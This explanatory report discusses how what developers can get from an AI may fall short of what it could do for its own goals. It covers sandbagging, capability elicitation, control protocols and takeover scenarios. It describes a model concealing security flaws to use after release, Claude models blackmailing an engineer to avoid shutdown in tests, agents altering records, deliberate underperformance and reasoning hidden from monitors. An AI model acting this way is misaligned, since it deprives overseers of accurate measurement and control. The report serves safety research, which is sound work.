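# Aligned capabilities: can what developers gain from an AI be separated from what the AI could use for its own goals?

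## What is the difference between what an AI can do and what its developers can get it to do?

Aligned capabilities are the things that developers can get an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do for their goals. The phrase has no settled definition in the research literature, but it is useful because a system may also have abilities that its developers cannot get it to use for them. Here, "own-use capability" means everything a system could do if doing it served a goal of its own, whether or not its developers can get it to do the same things for them. The "gap" on a given kind of task is the difference between own-use capability and aligned capability.

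These terms are unnecessary for describing a pocket calculator. Its designers decided what it would do and built circuits to do it, and a calculator that can multiply will multiply for anyone who presses the keys. Developers of modern AI models, by contrast, train a model first and then have to find out by trial what it can do.

### How a model comes by its abilities

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. In pretraining, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the model, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. Developers don't list what the model should learn, but to predict text well, it has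 to learn grammar and facts, as well as how programs run, how a proof proceeds and what a careless programmer's mistakes look like.

A pretrained model continues text, which may not help the user, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they apply the same algorithm as in pretraining to a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they supply no answers. The model makes attempts, a scorer (such as a person or a set of automatic tests) rates them, and the algorithm makes attempts like those that scored well more likely.

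*Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI about models that hide their aims, distinguishes further training that teaches an AI to do new things from training that changes what it is trying to do. The amount of training needed helps to tell them apart. If a model goes from failing at a task to doing it well after a few dozen examples, it is unlikely to have learned the whole skill from them. More likely, it learned the skill in pretraining and the examples got the model to use it. Researchers use the word elicitation for work that aims to make a model perform as well as it can, whether through prompting, training or extra tools.

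### What a training score leaves open

Training compares an AI's outputs with a standard and adjusts the AI's parameters until the outputs score well. This gives developers a long list of numbers that produces good outputs on the training examples, but no explanation of how it does so.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulty in general terms. Developers select a model's parameters by how well the model scores on the training data. If two settings of the parameters score equally well but behave differently on inputs that the training data did not cover, the score cannot distinguish between them. Which one the developers get then depends on the biases of the training method and on chance, including the parameters' random initial values.

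In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one episode to the next. During training an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. Visiting the spheres in the rewarded order and following the other bot would both have scored well in training. Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it, steering competently round obstacles but collecting one penalty after another. It could observe the penalties, yet it scored worse than an agent that did nothing would have.

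Shah and colleagues contrast this with a failure in which the agent lost the skill itself. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They reserve the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases like the one with the misleading bot, where the agent kept its skill but used it for the wrong goal.

Language models can fail in the same way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the model evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none, even though its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied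 "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user typed 6. Gopher could do the addition, but it had learned from the samples to ask at least one question first.

A system's propensity is what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Gopher could add, but its propensity was to ask. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that conflict with what its developers intend. Having an aim need not involve anything like human desire. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour if an observer can view that behaviour as performing some task well, without further tuning. They do not require the model to represent the goal internally or to want it. Own-use capability requires slightly more, because it concerns what a system would do in situations that have not yet come up. The aim must be stable enough that the system would use different abilities in different situations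 to reach it.

Ability and propensity also require different evidence. Evan Hubinger, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, argues that behavioural tests are probably enough to measure what a model is capable of, but that judging whether it is aligned will probably require understanding the mechanism inside it. One reason is that a model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, while a model that behaves well in a test has shown only that it behaves well there. The sphere-collecting agent, for example, behaved perfectly for as long as its guide was honest. Even for abilities, failure is weaker evidence than success, because a model may fail at something it is able to do.

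### Ten flaws, and a chess engine

Suppose a company asks a model to look for security flaws in a large program. The model can find ten but reports only six, and nothing the company tries, whether better instructions, more computing time or further training, gets it to report more. On this task the model's own-use capability is ten flaws, its aligned capability is six, and the gap is four.

The six reported flaws count toward both aligned and own-use capability, because the model could still exploit them until somebody repairs them. The two capabilities are therefore measures of what the same skills can be used for, and a single skill usually contributes to both. Once the company has repaired the six, only the model can use the remaining four, and the company does not know they exist.

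A model might stop at six because it is deliberately holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists sandbagging among several "underperformance behaviors", along with an aversion to harmful tasks that survives attempts to train it away. A model that learned from human writing may also imitate a human reviewer and stop where a human would have stopped, even though it could go further. In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) uses "sandbagging" to include unintended cases, and notes that a model might not know that it is capable of the task.

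In the invented example, these explanations have very different consequences. A model that hides four flaws to use them later is dangerous now, while one that imitates a human reviewer has no plan for them. The four flaws still count toward the second model's own-use capability if it would find them once it had its own reason to look harder.

A modern chess engine plays far better than any human, and all of that strength serves its user, who asks for the best move and gets it. The engine has no goal of its own that its strength could serve. One can describe it as trying to win, but only in the sense that its moves look like those of something trying to win. It does not plan anything beyond the board, and its skill would not help it get anything outside the game. Its aligned capability at chess is enormous and its own-use capability is nil, so the difference between the two has the opposite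 sign from the security model's.

These examples raise two separate questions. The first is whether developers can get the last four flaws out of the security model, so that its aligned capability matches what it could do for itself. The second is whether systems with much broader knowledge can be like the chess engine, which gives developers excellent results but could not act on them. Such systems would be desirable in medicine or materials science. A technique could achieve one of these goals and do nothing for the other. For example, training that drew out all ten flaws would close the gap completely but leave the security model just as able to exploit them.

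### What it means to be "capable"

All of this assumes that the security model "is able to" find ten flaws, though people have only seen it report six. That claim needs a definition of "able to", and researchers have offered several for different purposes.

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers needed a definition of capability to evaluate Codex, a model the company had trained to write computer code. They counted a model as capable of a task if it had the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity was latent, and they gave two conditions, either of which would be enough. The first is that somebody can make the model do the task by a technique that draws on abilities it already has, such as a better prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or direct edits to the model's parameters. The second is that the model is capable of some other task that requires doing this one.

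They used this definition to build a test for what they called intent misalignment. A model that produces output B when the user would prefer output A is intent misaligned if it can produce A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. For example, a model that writes bad code for a user who wants correct code is intent misaligned if it can write correct code and can tell whether the user wants it. A model without the first ability is merely weak, and one without the second is confused.

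To apply the test, the researchers gave Codex 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The examples were correct in one version and contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, in another. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Since Codex did better after correct examples, it was evidently able to write better code. To conclude that it could also tell what the user wanted, the researchers assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples had thrown the model off, as an upside-down view did to the sphere-collecting agent. They thought this unlikely because the public code Codex was trained on is full of such mistakes.

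They preferred the explanation that Codex is better described as trying to continue a text in kind than as trying to help, so it follows confused code with confused code. This is a real gap between ability and behaviour that involves no hidden plan, but it differs from the gap defined above. A clean prompt was enough to recover the better code, so the developers could get it, and it belongs to Codex's aligned capability. Only the model's default behaviour fell short. There are therefore three levels: what a system does when nobody tries very hard, what its developers can get from it when they do, and what it could do for a goal of its own. The Codex experiment measured the distance between the first two. The distance to the third is much harder to measure.

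The indirect condition is difficult to apply from the outside, though it might help because it counts abilities that nobody has seen a model exercise on request. Suppose the security model produces a repaired version of a program, and one of the flaws is gone. The model may have found the flaw, or it may have rewritten the whole function in a standard way that happens not to contain it. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs can rarely show that Y required X, because some other process might also have produced Y. Applying the condition properly requires either knowledge of the model's internals or an assumption about them.

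The condition does capture an important possibility, though. A system might use knowledge in its planning that it cannot state. A cyclist, for example, corrects her balance precisely but cannot say how, and practice at describing it may never change that. If a model had knowledge that was connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces answers, prompting and fine-tuning could both fail to bring out an ability that the model had been using all along.

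Shah and colleagues adapted their definition of capability from OpenAI's and kept only the direct part. A model is capable of task X in setting Y if someone can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, where "quickly" is relative to learning X from scratch. Both prompting and fine-tuning on a small amount of data count as tuning. They call the definition provisional and hope for better ones. It works well for their purpose, which is to distinguish an agent that has lost its skill from one that has kept it but puts it to the wrong use, because a little retraining is a sensible way to tell them apart.

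*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says that "capability" suggests skills as opposed to propensities, but its author does not know how to separate the two precisely. For practical purposes, the paper defines a capability as an upper bound on the score that a model will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors (concealed ways into a program) that a model slips into a company's code in a month. To find the upper bound, developers choose the measure, build a test task that resembles the dangerous one, push performance on the test as high as they can, and extrapolate to the real deployment.

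Redwood Research describes two purposes for pushing a model's performance up, and they correspond closely to the difference between misuse by people and use by the model for its own goals. The first is to bound what a malicious human could do with the model. Developers hire a team to play that human, and they mainly need to check whether the team is more skilled and better staffed than the people it stands in for. The second is to bound what the model itself might do if something in deployment triggered behaviour that the tests never did. This requires a stand-in at least as dangerous as the real model would be at its worst. Judging whether a stand-in meets that standard is much harder, and most of the post is about how developers might argue that it does.

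A developer can reason about own-use capability without knowing its exact value, because an upper bound can be too high and still be sound. In the invented example, an upper bound of twelve flaws would be loose but correct, while a bound of six would be wrong and would dangerously underestimate the model. The definition is less useful to someone who wants the model's labour, since knowing that a model could find at most twelve flaws does not produce a list of them.

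### The circularity objection

The hypothesis in the title of Carlsmith's post is, roughly, that developers who can check whether a task has been done can nearly always train a model to do it, provided the model is capable of it. A reader objected in the comments that this is either false or empty, depending on what "capable" means. Papers had so far defined a model as capable of a task if it can quickly be fine-tuned to do it. With that definition, the hypothesis becomes that if developers can fine-tune a model to do something, they can train it to do that thing, which is true of every model and therefore uninformative.

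The gap also disappears if we define own-use capability as whatever fine-tuning can bring out and aligned capability as whatever developers can bring out by any means, including fine-tuning. Own-use capability can then never exceed aligned capability. If no fine-tuning extracts the four flaws that the security model withholds, the definition implies that the model was never capable of finding them. A hostile model and an honest one are therefore the same by definition, without any experiment to compare them.

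A more practical worry is that a model may have abilities that fine-tuning cannot bring out. Redwood Research describes a possible future model that learns from experience as it works. Its developers trained it to learn over days, but it can also learn over a month. Because known training methods work poorly over such long periods, the developers might have no way to train the model to display month-long learning, or to train away a refusal to display it. The "quickly tuned" definition would then count the model as incapable of month-long learning, even though it may already be doing it regularly.

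The discussion under Carlsmith's post also produced a corrected definition, in which a model with goals is capable of X if it would do X whenever doing X was a valuable step towards those goals. Another comment put this more briefly, saying that a model is capable of X if it would do X when actively trying to. Neither definition mentions what developers can get the model to do. That becomes a separate empirical question, and the gap between the two can be large, small or zero. The security model is capable of finding ten flaws because it would find ten if it needed a way into the program. Its developers get it to find only six, which is a separate fact about them and their methods.

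The goal-based definition doesn't apply to a system without goals, so the same commenter offered a companion for models that do not strategically interfere with their own training. Such a model is capable of X if it would start doing X after fine-tuning on a small hypothetical set of demonstrations, a thousand at most, written by people who know how to do the task. Developers may be able to recognise a break-in when they see one but have no idea how to carry it out, in which case nobody can write the demonstrations. The model still has the ability, because it would respond to the demonstrations if they existed, but the developers can't get it to use that ability. A definition that uses fine-tuning can therefore avoid being circular, because the fine-tuning that defines the ability differs from any the developers can perform.

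"Can get it to do X" needs a limit too, because almost any model will do almost anything after enough further training. The proposal allowed developers to use any method that cost up to about 1 per cent of the pretraining budget. In a test case from the same discussion, a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and $1,000 on fine-tuning, finds that the model succeeds at a task half the time, and declares it incapable. Later someone spends $1 million on fine-tuning and the model succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Since $1 million is 1 per cent of the pretraining budget, the proposed rule implies that the developer could have got the model to do the task from the beginning. The first result was lower because the developer spent so little on fine-tuning, so it doesn't show a gap between what the model could do and what its developer could get it to do.

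The million-dollar run involved so much training that it may instead have taught the model something it did not have before and could not have used for its own purposes however hard it tried. In a more extreme case, somebody might re-examine GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, with the techniques of 2033 and find that it can do a task everyone had thought beyond it. If the attempts in both years were cheap, the result shows little, since cheap attempts fail for many mundane reasons. If both were expensive, the later one may have taught the model the task. Small budgets lead developers to underestimate what the model could already do, large ones add new abilities, and no budget in between avoids both errors.

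The 1 per cent allowance also assumes that developers have only a few abilities to worry about. Training a model separately to stop holding back on each of a thousand tasks, at 1 per cent each, would cost ten times as much as pretraining. Developers could afford to cover that many tasks only if the training carried over, for instance if training the model on ten tasks also stopped it from holding back on the other 990. The commenter who raised the problem hoped for something like this.

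Capability is harder to measure under the goal-based definition. Directly testing whether a model would do X if X served its goals requires a situation that developers have usually not created and often should not create. Suppose that during testing a model finds a flaw in the company's own systems, doesn't mention it because the company would repair it, and uses it after release. By the goal-based definition, the model was capable of the attack throughout, but the testers would have seen the same results from a model that had found nothing.

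## Why does the gap matter for takeover and for surprise?

A model that conceals a security flaw it has found and uses it after release has an advantage over the company that tested it. Similar advantages across many tasks could contribute to a takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. People might lose an open competition because they cannot match what the systems do in pursuit of their own goals. They might also fail to defend themselves because their tests led them to underestimate the systems.

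### Copying an AI's strategy

If an AI with conflicting aims controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources and people controlled the other 99 per cent, people might hope to keep at least 99 per cent of the future, on average. Paul Christiano examined this hope in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It is based on a proof by Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*.

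Taylor considers a game in which n players divide a total of 1 into nonnegative shares. Player i's share, sᵢ, depends on the actions all the players choose and on some fact X about the world, which they may not know. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k whatever X is, provided it knows how the other players choose their actions.

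In the example, k is 100, and each player represents 1 per cent of the world's resources. People divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. Each group independently chooses its action by the AI's method, including any randomness in it. Because the game is symmetric, all 100 parties have the same expected share, 1/100, so people's combined expected share is 99/100. They don't need good guesses about X, since copying gives each group the same prospects as the AI. They also don't need to be better coordinated than the AI, because the groups act separately.

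A minority has no such guarantee. Taylor describes another symmetric game, in which the players who choose the most popular action split the total. Any majority can secretly pick one action at random from a long list and take nearly everything, because outsiders will rarely guess it. People would therefore lose the general guarantee if they lost their majority.

Applying this reasoning to the real world relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI makes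 money by trading, an aligned AI can make the same trades and give its users the proceeds. Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption in general. He gives the example of a parliament with obscure rules, where some manoeuvres might favour one set of values and have no equivalent for another.

Taylor had already pointed out that people must know something about the AI's strategy to copy it. Real strategies also depend on circumstances such as location, so it is unclear how to translate one agent's plan into an equivalent plan for another.

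A gap between own-use and aligned capability causes a more basic failure. Suppose the AI designs a much cheaper way to make solar cells for its own factories, but its developers cannot get it, or any other system, to produce such a design for them. People can see that solar cells are profitable and copy the AI's decision to invest in them, but without the design they earn less from the same investment. The game is then no longer symmetric, so the proof does not apply.

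For a single system, strategy-stealing means that the AI is equally good at pursuing all the different things its users might want. A comment titled *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists several reasons to doubt this, including that it is easier to build AIs, and institutions, to pursue goals that are easy to check. It is much harder to check whether people will still be able to steer their own future in fifty years than whether a bank balance is growing, and developers may be unable to get the same quality of work towards the harder goal. The comment also notes that Taylor's argument requires a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the real world, a small party can threaten to destroy things that everyone values, and copying its strategy may not protect anyone.

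### How fast a small share can grow

A lasting advantage can let an AI overtake people even if it starts with far fewer resources. Suppose the AI's resources double every year because it can use abilities that people cannot, while people's resources grow by half. If the AI starts with 1 unit and people start with 99, then after t years the AI has 2ᵗ units and people have 99 × 1.5ᵗ. The AI overtakes them when (4/3)ᵗ exceeds 99, which first happens in year 16.

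| Year | AI's resources | People's resources | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 | 752 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,709 | 15% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 43,351 | 43% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,027 | 50.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 329,200 | 76% |

People grow richer throughout, and for the first several years their lead looks secure. If both sides grew at the same rate, as successful strategy-stealing would imply, the AI's share would stay at 1 per cent. The starting share matters much less than the difference in growth rates. An AI that began with one millionth of the world's resources would still overtake people in year 49.

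No real economy would follow this table for long. Growth rates change, and people could shut the AI down or confiscate its holdings well before year 16, since they would probably notice an AI that owned 15 per cent of the world. But they would have to recognise the danger while they could still act on it, and that depends on how well they know what the AI can do.

### Safety arguments that rest on inability

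*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to avoid severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined there as AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Part of the plan is to write safety cases, which are arguments that outsiders can assess and that aim to show developers have reduced a risk to an appropriate level. The simplest is an inability argument, which says that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Developers support it with tests of dangerous capabilities.

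The invented security model shows how such an argument can fail. Suppose the company's policy is to isolate any model that can find eight or more flaws in a reference program. The model reports six but could find ten. The company concludes that the model cannot mount a serious attack and connects it to the internal network. The company has followed its policy correctly, but the policy is based on how many flaws the model reports, which can be fewer than it could find.

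Google DeepMind's researchers argue that many inability arguments about misuse by people also apply to misaligned AI. If a model is too weak at cyberattacks for a skilled human to cause harm with it, it probably cannot cause harm through cyberattacks on its own. This inference is reasonable if the skilled human can get the model to do everything it could do for itself, but it fails when there is a gap, because the human then cannot.

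Developers could instead test for abilities that a misaligned AI would need for almost any harmful plan. It would have to understand its own situation, work out that gaining power or hiding its aims would help it, and act subtly enough to escape notice. Such tests cover many kinds of harm at once. But models are likely to acquire these abilities before they can carry out any particular attack, so developers will eventually need tests for specific harms as well. A model with these abilities also has an incentive to hide them, and some models have already deliberately underperformed in simple tests that gave them a reason to. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that inability arguments for misaligned models "may stop applying soon".

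Developers' next line of defence is control, meaning safeguards such as monitoring that should prevent harm even if the model is misaligned. To test the safeguards, a red team (people playing the attacker) prompts or fine-tunes the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a damaging act, and checks whether the monitors catch it. Developers then don't have to show that the model is weak, but the red team still has to get the model to attack as well as it could for its own goals. If the team can't, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

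A hidden surplus can also make steady progress look sudden. Google DeepMind's plan assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then find and fix mistaken assumptions as models improve. But even if a model's real ability rises steadily from six flaws to ten over successive versions, developers may see six each time. When something leads the model to use its full ability, they face four versions' worth of progress at once.

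### Does alignment keep pace with capability?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, predicted in 2022 that some AI system will eventually become good at fields far from anything in its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He expects that the training that made it serve its developers will not carry over as fully, and he calls this transition the "sharp left turn". In this report's terms, a gap would open because own-use capability would expand rapidly into new fields while aligned capability would not.

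His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire, which served that end in their environment. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't make it their overriding goal. They invented condoms and kept enjoying good food. The abilities that selection produced also worked for building rockets, but human desires became less closely tied to reproductive success.

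The argument doesn't depend on biology. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, because those lessons are useful nearly everywhere. Soares compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", a basin that systems slide into from different starting points. This convergence doesn't determine what the system is trying to achieve. Training can correct wrong beliefs because they tend to produce failed predictions, but a goal that merely happens to fit the training examples, like that of the sphere-collecting agent, produces no such failures until the system reaches a new situation.

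Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to follow instructions in English and to let certain characters remove it from the game. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. When the AI becomes far more capable, its habits of accurate reasoning remain useful in the new setting. But its willingness to be removed conflicts with almost any aim it might have, since it can achieve little after removal, so Soares expects the AI to lose that willingness.

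Critics reply that evolution is a poor model for AI development. Natural selection could not foresee problems, inspect a brain or intervene when humans began to behave unexpectedly, and developers can do at least some of these things. Critics also argue that alignment may generalise further than capability, because people often know what they want without knowing how to get it. Hardly anyone could build a nuclear weapon, for example, but most people have a view on whether a stranger should. An AI that learned such views from human writing would have guidance about actions well beyond its current abilities.

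Much of the disagreement depends on how independently future AI will work. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people have transformed their abilities by generating ideas, discarding the bad ones and building on the rest. This gave them choices their ancestors never faced. If people review each discovery an AI makes, they can say what they want as new options appear. An AI that went through thousands of rounds of discovery alone would face situations about which nobody had expressed a preference, and its motives would have to stay reliable without correction.

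### What Anthropic's training experiments add

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how far alignment training carries over to new settings. The researchers, at Claude's developer Anthropic, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In these tests the model acted as an agent, reading email and using software tools, but nearly all of its safety training had been ordinary chat without tools. The researchers concluded that this gap in the training was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. The model's skills worked in the new setting, but its good behaviour carried over less reliably, which is a modest example of what Soares describes.

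The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant passed up the chance to misbehave. This reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and roughly three times as much of this data brought it to about 1 per cent.

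They then tried a dataset that looked much less like the tests, in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Training on this dataset produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest earlier set of dilemmas. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

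These results count against the strongest reading of Soares's claim, which is that alignment training produces only shallow habits. Soares said in advance that a model's ability to answer moral questions would be little evidence either way, but Kutasov and colleagues measured what a model did with tools in situations quite unlike its training. However, the model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to a particular character. The model also had to generalise less far than in the cases that worry Soares. It went from giving advice to handling a company's email, not to inventing new technology or working for months without supervision.

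Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models that received identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents. This supports Soares's point that good behaviour in training only partly determines a system's aims, and it shows that developers have some influence over the rest.

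Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues had tried many versions of their data to find the ones that worked best. Training can carry over widely, but developers can't assume that a given dataset will make it do so.

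Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Surprise becomes more likely as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, because developers who read their outputs will see less of what the models can work out. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into inspecting models' internal activity directly, partly to investigate recent incidents of unwanted behaviour.

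### From a hidden ability to a takeover

Even a badly misaligned model with abilities its developers have missed is a long way from controlling the world. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* separates several steps that would be lumped together in a general warning about powerful AI.

More capable models may be more likely to become misaligned without anyone noticing, particularly if they do more reasoning that people cannot read. Companies also give them more work and more freedom because they are more useful. If a more capable model does turn against its developers, it is more likely to succeed. It might quietly sabotage safety research while doing its assigned job, or escape the company's control. Taking over after an escape would require far greater ability, because the model would have to outcompete humanity.

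A model's chance of succeeding at a takeover depends on its own-use capability, but the work and freedom it receives depend mainly on its aligned capability, because companies hand over important tasks to systems that do them well. A model with a large gap might therefore seem mediocre and receive few opportunities. That would limit the damage it could do, though its developers would probably also guard against it less carefully.

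Its author roughly estimates the risk for a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. The risk would be about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of takeover for an AI that triples the speed of AI research, about 5 per cent for one that speeds it up tenfold, and about 25 per cent for one just able to automate it fully. These are one researcher's guesses, and the post describes them as very uncertain. They are based on research speed as a measure of capability, so they rely on developers seeing roughly what a model can do. The author also expects AIs to become obviously powerful before the risk becomes huge, which would make it easier to persuade people of the danger. A large gap would weaken that expectation, since a system could become powerful before it looked useful.

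### When a gap does no harm

A gap need not lead to either kind of danger. If the security model stops at six flaws only because it is imitating a human reviewer, and its aims never conflict with its developers' wishes, the only loss to the company is that it doesn't learn about the other four. The gap could still matter if someone stole the model and found a better way to draw out its abilities, but the threat would then come from the thief.

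A gap may also be too small to matter. If the AI in the earlier calculation grew by 55 per cent a year and people by 50 per cent, it would overtake them in year 141 instead of year 16. People would have more than a century to learn its methods or take away its resources. If they could get equally good work from other AI systems, the first AI's advantage would disappear, even if nobody ever aligned it.

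Both replies are sound in principle but hard for developers to rely on. Harmless imitation and deliberate concealment can produce the same six reports, and developers cannot easily show that a surplus they failed to measure is small. Small differences also matter more in some fields than others. An economic advantage takes years to build up, but an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender doesn't know about.

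Closing the gap would not make a misaligned model safe, but its developers would at least know how strong their safeguards had to be.

### Safety and benefits as separate goals

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a takeover, in which AI systems that have escaped their developers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI (AI far better than any human expert at almost every mental task) could do for people. He thinks the central problem is that pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety.

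People could achieve Safety and give up Benefits, for instance by not building superintelligent agents. Carlsmith calls this "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if necessary. People could also build these agents and keep them under control, but be able to use them safely only for limited tasks such as mathematical research. He calls this "handling" the alignment problem, and reserves "solving" it for cases where people achieve both Safety and Benefits and can also safely get the agents to use their main beneficial capabilities. His standard for this is how well an AI would perform if it were trying its best to do the task in the desired way.

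Developers can handle the problem and avoid a takeover while a very large gap remains. An AI might be able to design a cure for a disease while its developers can safely get only theorems from it. Patients would then go without the cure unless the developers found help elsewhere. Carlsmith points out that there may be several other sources, including narrower AI systems and enhanced human thinking.

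He cares most about what he calls transition benefits, meaning help with the arrival of advanced AI, such as making the next generation of systems safe or improving cooperation between governments. A gap in these areas would be especially harmful, because developers who could not get such help from their own systems would have to rely mostly on human effort to deal with rival AIs and less cautious competitors.

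## If developers can check the result, can they always get the AI to do the task?

When the hypothetical security model reports a flaw, the company can check it by trying the break-in, but it can't check whether the model has reported every flaw it could find. Carlsmith's "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis offers some hope that checking individual flaws is enough to get the model to report the rest. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model that isn't wildly superhuman is capable of a task and people can check whether it has done it, they can get it to do the task with existing training techniques, such as fine-tuning. Carlsmith was unsure whether this is true and proposed it as a question for research.

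"People" can mean a large organisation that spends weeks on each check and uses other AI systems to help. A task is checkable if they can tell that the model has done it, even if they could not have done it themselves. This rules out tasks where the model could produce a convincing fake, so the better a model is at faking, the fewer tasks qualify. Faking does less to hide a model's abilities in a test of dangerous ones. If testers ask it to break into a computer and turn the whole screen green, it could fail the task by leaving one pixel unchanged, but the testers would still know that it had broken in.

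A weaker hypothesis makes the same claim only about tasks that people can already do. It is easier to defend, because people who can do a task can show the model what it should have done. It is also enough for some purposes, such as testing whether an AI could copy itself onto new servers. Skilled engineers can do many of the steps this would take, so testers could demonstrate them.

The rare exceptions matter more when a company wants to conclude that no flaws remain than when it wants help with repairs. To draw that conclusion, it has to know that this task is not an exception. If it can't identify exceptions in advance, the model's failure to find more flaws is weak evidence that none remain. A company that wants help with repairs benefits from every flaw the model reports, even if the model withholds others.

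### The blue banana

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman described a clear case of a checkable task. An AI gets control of the keyboard of a computer with no network connection. Its task is to take over the system and make a blue banana appear on the screen. Anyone watching can see whether it has succeeded, even if they don't understand the method and would never have detected it.

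Carlsmith used this example to ask whether people can train an unwilling model to hack the computer when they don't know how to do it themselves. He supposed that only someone who had hacked the computer could display the banana, and that the model knows how to hack it but would rather do anything else.

With reinforcement learning, the model might make eight attempts from the same starting point. An automatic scorer gives 1 to any attempt that produces the banana and 0 to the rest. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt gets a value of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters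 to make the successful attempt more likely and the failures less likely. The next group of eight will probably contain more successes, and after enough rounds the model produces the banana reliably.

The model's parameters already contained the knowledge of the hack, so nobody had to explain it. The scorer only had to pick out the attempts that used that knowledge. This is the main argument for the hypothesis.

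Shulman's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised the case of a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, who had to deliver research results to keep his job but could still pass secrets to his real employers. Shulman replied that the spy's job was not sabotage, and that the project's managers could not make small random changes to his nervous system and keep the ones that made him more helpful. Gradient descent does something much closer to this. Shulman thought it possible but relatively unlikely that an AI could systematically hide its abilities while training directly rewarded it for showing them.

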